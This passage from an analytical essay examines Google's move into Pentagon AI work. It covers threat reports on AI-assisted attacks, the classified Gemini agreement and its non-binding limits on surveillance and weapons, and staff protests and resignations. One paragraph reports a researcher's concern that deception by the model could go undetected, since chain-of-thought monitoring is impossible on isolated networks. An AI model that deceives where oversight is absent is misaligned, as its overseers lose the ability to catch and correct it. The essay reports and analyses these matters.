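The May edition, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), is harder to reconcile with it. Google had found criminals preparing a mass attack with a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw still unknown to the software's maker. The exploit got around two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, though the attacker still needed a valid password. Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the code, partly because the script contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Google alerted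 the software's maker and may have stopped the attack before it began.

By September, another criminal group had used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login credentials in under six hours, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving from simple prompts to groups of AI agents that act on their own.

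Walker's claim was therefore reasonable when he made it, and his "for now" was a sensible qualification. The later findings also strengthen the second premise of his argument, since attackers did adopt AI quickly. However, most of this evidence comes from Google, which sells defences against such attacks. *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), the Google post that announced the November findings, also promoted the company's AI Threat Defense product. The technical detail in the 2025 and May 2026 editions makes fabrication very unlikely, but Google has little reason to understate the threat. The reports also do not settle whether defenders are still ahead, because Google counts new kinds of attack and does not measure how attackers and defenders compare.

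### The American lead over China

At Aspen in July 2025, Walker called the AI race with China "neck and neck", then said that the United States had gone from years ahead to "months ahead", which is not quite the same. The models available at the end of 2026 support the second description. The strongest public models were still American, and the best models whose weights anyone can download were Chinese and some months behind. Manuel's forecast on the same panel, that China would reach parity in 2025, was too early.

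Walker also told the audience that the United States had led in 60 of 64 critical technologies in 2003 and that China now led in 57. His source was the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). Coughter's summary of the institute's 2024 findings gives the same totals, but for the periods 2003 to 2007 and 2019 to 2023. Walker presented the figures as a ranking of who leads in the technologies themselves, whereas ASPI counts the most cited 10 per cent of research papers in each field. *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* (2025), an article on the institute's own site, The Strategist, explains that the tracker measures research performance and "not a country's overall strength in critical technologies".

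The trend he described has continued. ASPI expanded its list to 74 technologies, and China led in 66 of them in the December 2025 update and in 69 by March 2026, according to *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* in The Strategist. One of the three in which China gained the lead was natural language processing, the field behind chatbots. China then led in influential papers on language technology, while American companies still had the best language models. The tracker may be a useful guide to where each country will be in ten years, as ASPI intends, but it was weak evidence for how close the race was in 2025.

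Walker's conclusion hardly depended on how large he thought America's lead in AI was. In 2024 he wrote that America and its allies led in some AI fields and trailed in others, in January 2025 that the country had a narrow lead, and in July that the race was neck and neck. Each time he called for faster adoption and closer work with companies like Google. A shrinking lead could still be part of the real reason Google changed its position, since he said the company had thought not long before that America was years ahead. But it would explain greater urgency about AI in general, and the United States could have responded to that urgency without Google's help on weapons.

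## What Walker told employees and what Google contracted to do

As the Maven contract ran out in early 2019, Walker emailed staff that Google would still not renew it, but that an unnamed technology company would take over and run some of the work on Google's cloud. The Intercept obtained the email.

### Renting computers to Maven's next contractor

Walker was precise about which product the new contractor would use. It was "basic compute service, rather than Cloud AI or other Cloud Services".

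With basic computing, the customer rents processors and storage and installs its own software. A cloud AI service also includes a trained model or the tools to build one, so Google would have been supplying part of the system that recognised the objects in the footage. The AI Principles covered AI that Google designed or deployed, so on a literal reading they did not cover rented processors.

The distinction is fairly convincing about Google's responsibility, because its engineers would no longer shape the product and the contractor could have rented similar machines from Amazon or Microsoft. It is less convincing about what Google contributed, because neural networks need a lot of computing power and the software would still label objects for the same analysts. The Maven team kept Google's algorithms, so Google's servers may even have been running a version of the company's earlier work.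 Walker did not specify the workloads or how Google would be paid, and a spokesperson would only repeat his email.

Walker wrote that the internal review had approved the new contractor, so Google did not treat basic computing as wholly outside its rules. Outsiders know of very few of the review's decisions on military work, and they know of this one from a leak.

### "Strict prohibitions" and "more nuanced conversations"

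At an all-staff meeting in February 2025, Walker defended removing the exclusion list. According to the Guardian, he told employees that much had changed since 2018 and that "strict prohibitions" no longer suited "more nuanced conversations".

This was more candid than Google's published explanation, which never mentioned that Google had removed the prohibitions, or a later interview with Hassabis, who had co-signed that explanation. "Nothing's changed about our principles," Hassabis said, arguing that the fundamental test had always been whether benefits substantially outweighed harms. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, quotes the interview in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) and objects that a principle is a commitment made in advance so that people cannot talk themselves out of it later.

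Walker's phrase suggests that Google would judge military uses one by one instead of ruling out whole categories. Google did so at least once, when it withdrew from a drone project in 2026. But in its largest AI agreements with the Pentagon, it left the choice of uses to the customer.

### The contracts, 2022 to 2026

Google's military business was growing before it changed its rules. Turner writes that the 2018 principles led the company to drop its bid for the JEDI cloud contract that year. In December 2022, while the exclusion list was still in force, Google won a share of a successor cloud programme. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* covers most of the steps that followed.

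| Date | Deal or launch | What Google provides |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Share of the $9 billion Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability | Cloud computing |
| 2025 | AI award worth up to $200 million | AI tools |
| November 2025 | Agreement for all lawful purposes | AI models on unclassified systems |
| December 2025 | GenAI.mil, a Pentagon portal | The Gemini chatbot |
| March 2026 | Rollout to a workforce of three million | Gemini agents that carry out routine tasks on unclassified networks |
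| 27 April 2026 | The classified agreement | Access to Gemini on classified networks |

The November 2025 agreement attracted little attention at the time. According to DIGITIMES, which cited a report in The Information, it let the military use Google's models for all lawful purposes, but only in unclassified settings. Google had therefore accepted the most disputed phrase five months before the protest over classified work. It was still undecided whether the same broad permission would extend to networks that Google could not observe.

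Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) reports that when the Pentagon announced the Gemini agents in March 2026, Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said "we'll get to classified and top secret".

By then the Pentagon was in open conflict with Anthropic, a rival AI company in which Google was investing. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the government moved to cancel the company's contracts. According to DIGITIMES, Google proposed its own contract language to prevent the military from using its AI for either purpose without human oversight.

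### What the classified agreement permits

*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (Bloomberg, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April. A Google spokesperson said the company had amended an existing contract to give the Pentagon API access, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model.

The full text of the agreement is not public, but The Information reported the main terms, and Turner reproduces them. The Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose". The parties agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons, including software for selecting targets, "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government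 asks, and it has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions.

The restriction covers only domestic surveillance, so it does not protect foreigners. The condition about human oversight could apply to both surveillance and weapons, or only to weapons. If it applies to both, the clause does not even discourage mass surveillance of Americans when there is suitable human oversight.

The wording probably does not bind the Pentagon, because "not intended for" describes a purpose without forbidding anything. A lawyer who wanted an obligation would normally write "shall not". Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, compared the terms with those of OpenAI's own classified deal. He said that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use the company's models for certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and that "even that contractual guarantee is not present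 in Google's deal" (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). On his reading, Google would also have to remove any technical safeguard that blocked a lawful use. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

Bullock also cautioned that unpublished sections of OpenAI's contract might undermine its assurances. Any clauses of Google's contract that have not leaked could likewise weaken its restriction further, but they could also strengthen it.

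If the clause is not binding, the remaining limit is the law, which allows government agencies to buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI. Legal experts told Fortune that this could amount to mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon already buys such data regularly, according to the *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren.

For weapons, much depends on who decides what oversight is "appropriate", which in practice is likely to be the Pentagon. In June 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum to speed up military use of AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), expected the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons to be revised soon, with potentially radical effects. The memorandum also tells agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern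 of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy, so a supplier that objected too often would risk losing its contract.

Google would also struggle to notice a breach. Classified networks have no connection to the public internet, and according to The Next Web, the company cannot see the requests, the answers or the decisions that follow. Google told Reuters that it was providing API access to commercial models, "including on Google infrastructure", which might suggest that it could supervise their use. Turner thinks this is misleading. He guesses that Google installs servers inside the military's isolated system.

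Turner also concludes from this arrangement that deception by the model could go undetected, even if every officer uses the system lawfully. Developers can look for deception in a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering, and Google's own safety framework discusses this method. But Google's staff cannot read that reasoning on an isolated network, and Turner doubts that the military has trained people to do it.

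A Google DeepMind researcher told Fortune that models like Gemini are currently too large and slow to run on a drone, but was more worried about the precedent for later systems. However, a model can help choose a target without running on the drone, and the contract explicitly mentions target selection.

### The memo of 28 April 2026

The day after the signing, Walker sent staff a memo. "We have proudly worked with defence departments since Google's earliest days," he wrote, according to the Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract*. He argued that staying engaged with governments would help democracies benefit from responsible technology. He added that Google had done classified work before, on cybersecurity, translation for diplomats and veterans' healthcare.

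Walker's examples are much milder than what the contract allows. The Pentagon may use Gemini for any lawful purpose on networks that also handle mission planning and weapons targeting. He had given similar examples in the 2019 email: cybersecurity, search and rescue, training and healthcare. Such examples roughly matched the military work Google said it wanted in 2019, but by 2026 they described only the least controversial part of what it had agreed to.

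Walker wrote that AI tools are "not appropriate" for the two disputed uses, domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. That is a fair paraphrase of the contract, but like the contract, it only states an opinion, which the Pentagon is free to disregard. An employee could easily read it as a limit that Google had secured.

He also wrote that Google would support military uses "in line with the approaches of other major AI labs". OpenAI and xAI had signed similar deals, but Anthropic had refused. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, told Fortune that, on the available evidence, Google's terms looked "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's.

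Finally, Walker argued that governments already use open-source AI for national security. If so, a refusal by Google would deny them less than the protesters thought. But the Pentagon evidently still wanted Gemini, and open-source software has no supplier required to adjust its safety filters on request.

The DeepMind researcher told Fortune that the memo never explicitly acknowledged the agreement, and that many staff still did not know about the agreement a week later. Turner learned of the deal at 11:45 p.m. from a Signal group chat, and says Google never announced it internally.

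### Drone swarms and Golden Dome

Google turned down at least one Pentagon project in the same period. It had entered a $100 million prize contest to build technology that turns spoken commands such as "left" into instructions for swarms of autonomous drones. Its submission was among the successful ones, but on 11 February 2026 Google told the government that it was withdrawing. It officially cited a lack of "resourcing", but The Next Web and Turner both report that the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records that Bloomberg reviewed.

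This is good evidence that the review process could still stop a project a year after the weapons ban ended. It is also evidence that someone at Google had thought the contest was worth entering. Google did not give the Pentagon an ethical reason, perhaps because it was negotiating over classified work at the time and did not want to resemble Anthropic.

The two decisions fit a distinction that Manyika and Hassabis had kept in 2025, between custom development and general-purpose technology. Google would sell the Pentagon a standard model but would not build a system to command armed or potentially armed drones. The 2018 exclusion list might have led to much the same result. Its test was a technology's principal purpose, and Gemini's is not to injure people, so Google could have argued that the list allowed the classified agreement. Critics could have cited the list's surveillance item and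 the phrase "directly facilitate" in response.

Turner accepts that the drone decision shows a review "with teeth". But he objects that reviewers cannot weigh benefits against harms when the contract allows any lawful use and nobody will tell Google which uses the military has chosen. Reviewers can catch a product designed as a weapon, but not a general model that the customer later uses as part of one.

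The talks over Golden Dome, the planned missile shield, raise a related problem because Google would supply infrastructure for someone else's military system, as with Maven's successor in 2019. Stanciuc reports that the Pentagon wants a group of companies to keep data flowing to the shield's command software during an attack, and that the discussions with Google have covered storage, networking and cybersecurity. Other companies, including Anduril and Palantir, are building the command software. The talks are at an early stage. A Pentagon official said no final decision had been made, and Google declined to comment. A missile shield is easier to defend ethically than a drone swarm, and even Turner's proposed restrictions made an exception for systems that shoot down munitions.

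### Why the second protest failed

On the day Google signed, more than 600 employees asked Pichai in a letter to refuse all classified work. More than 20 of them were directors or vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The signers argued that only a refusal could guarantee that Google would not become associated with inhumane or extremely harmful uses. About a third withheld their names for fear of retaliation. By early May the letter had around a thousand signatures, compared with roughly 4,000 on the 2018 Maven letter.

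Timing is part of the explanation. In 2018 employees had nearly three months between the first news reports and Greene's announcement, and the contract they opposed was small and due to expire, so Google could satisfy them by not renewing it. In 2026 they were asking the company to give up an entire market, and it signed within hours of their letter. Management had earlier warnings, though. In February about 250 employees had petitioned Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to stop any deal that crossed the two red lines.

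Staff had also lost bargaining power. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and the hope of replacing engineers with AI had weakened them. Employees had first heard about Maven on an internal mailing list. Nolan said Google had closed many such lists and its internal social network after 2018, which made organising harder.

The biggest difference was probably outside the company. In 2018 Google risked losing business if it left. By 2026 it had seen the government try to punish Anthropic for refusing, and according to Turner, a Pentagon memo of 9 January had given all AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" terms. Competitors had already agreed. Some officials also hesitated to rely on Google because of Maven and feared it might "bow out again", the New York Times reported in March. The 2018 protest had made the later one harder to win, because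 another retreat would have confirmed those fears.

Google could still have held out for binding terms before signing, and a company of its size might have survived a dispute better than Anthropic. But because of these pressures, refusing would have hurt Google far more than in 2018, and the protesters had less leverage.

### The researchers who left and Google's answer

Turner had offered management an alternative to outright refusal. His 25-page proposal would have required human control over each use of force and barred the use of AI to profile people who were not already under investigation. A panel of seven senior staff would have advised on defence contracts and reported each year to Google's AI employees. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. Some of their subordinates discussed it with him, but he never received a decision. He left on 9 June, according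 to his shorter account, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

Turner is a party to the dispute, and he acknowledges that readers cannot check his accounts of private conversations. He also assumes that Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to resign, which is hard to know. But others who left describe the same lack of consultation. René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security, wrote that the decisions were "just being decided by top-level management", according to *A Google Director Quit Over the Company’s Pentagon AI Deal* (2026).

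Two more DeepMind researchers resigned in October. Andreas Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have no veto over how the Pentagon used its AI and limited visibility into that use (excerpted in Slashdot, *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military*, 2026). Sofia Liguori, who had worked on routing electricity more efficiently, objected to Google's contracts with Israel as well as the Pentagon. She told Biddle that she could not stay at a company that was going to help kill people (*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026). DeepMind staff in Britain had begun a campaign for union recognition in May (Nolan, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, 2026).

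Google told the BBC that it follows "a consistent process for reviewing and entering these contracts", which includes checking them against its AI Principles and acceptable use policies. It added that employees have safe channels for raising concerns and that it forbids retaliation. Google said more clearly here than in either of its two progress reports that it reviews military deals. The statement does not cover who reviewed the classified agreement, whether anyone objected, or how the reviewers assessed uses they could not foresee. It also does not address Kirsch's point about control.

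Those answers, if they exist, are in internal records, and what the military does with Gemini is classified. Leaks have revealed the contract's main terms and the outcome of two reviews, but not the reviewers' reasoning, nor whether Walker helped negotiate the agreement or only defended it. Former employees may reveal more, although Liguori told the BBC that her contract in principle barred her from criticising Google for life. In November 2026 Breese reported in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that Liguori's challenge had helped force the company to reverse its position on gagging former staff.
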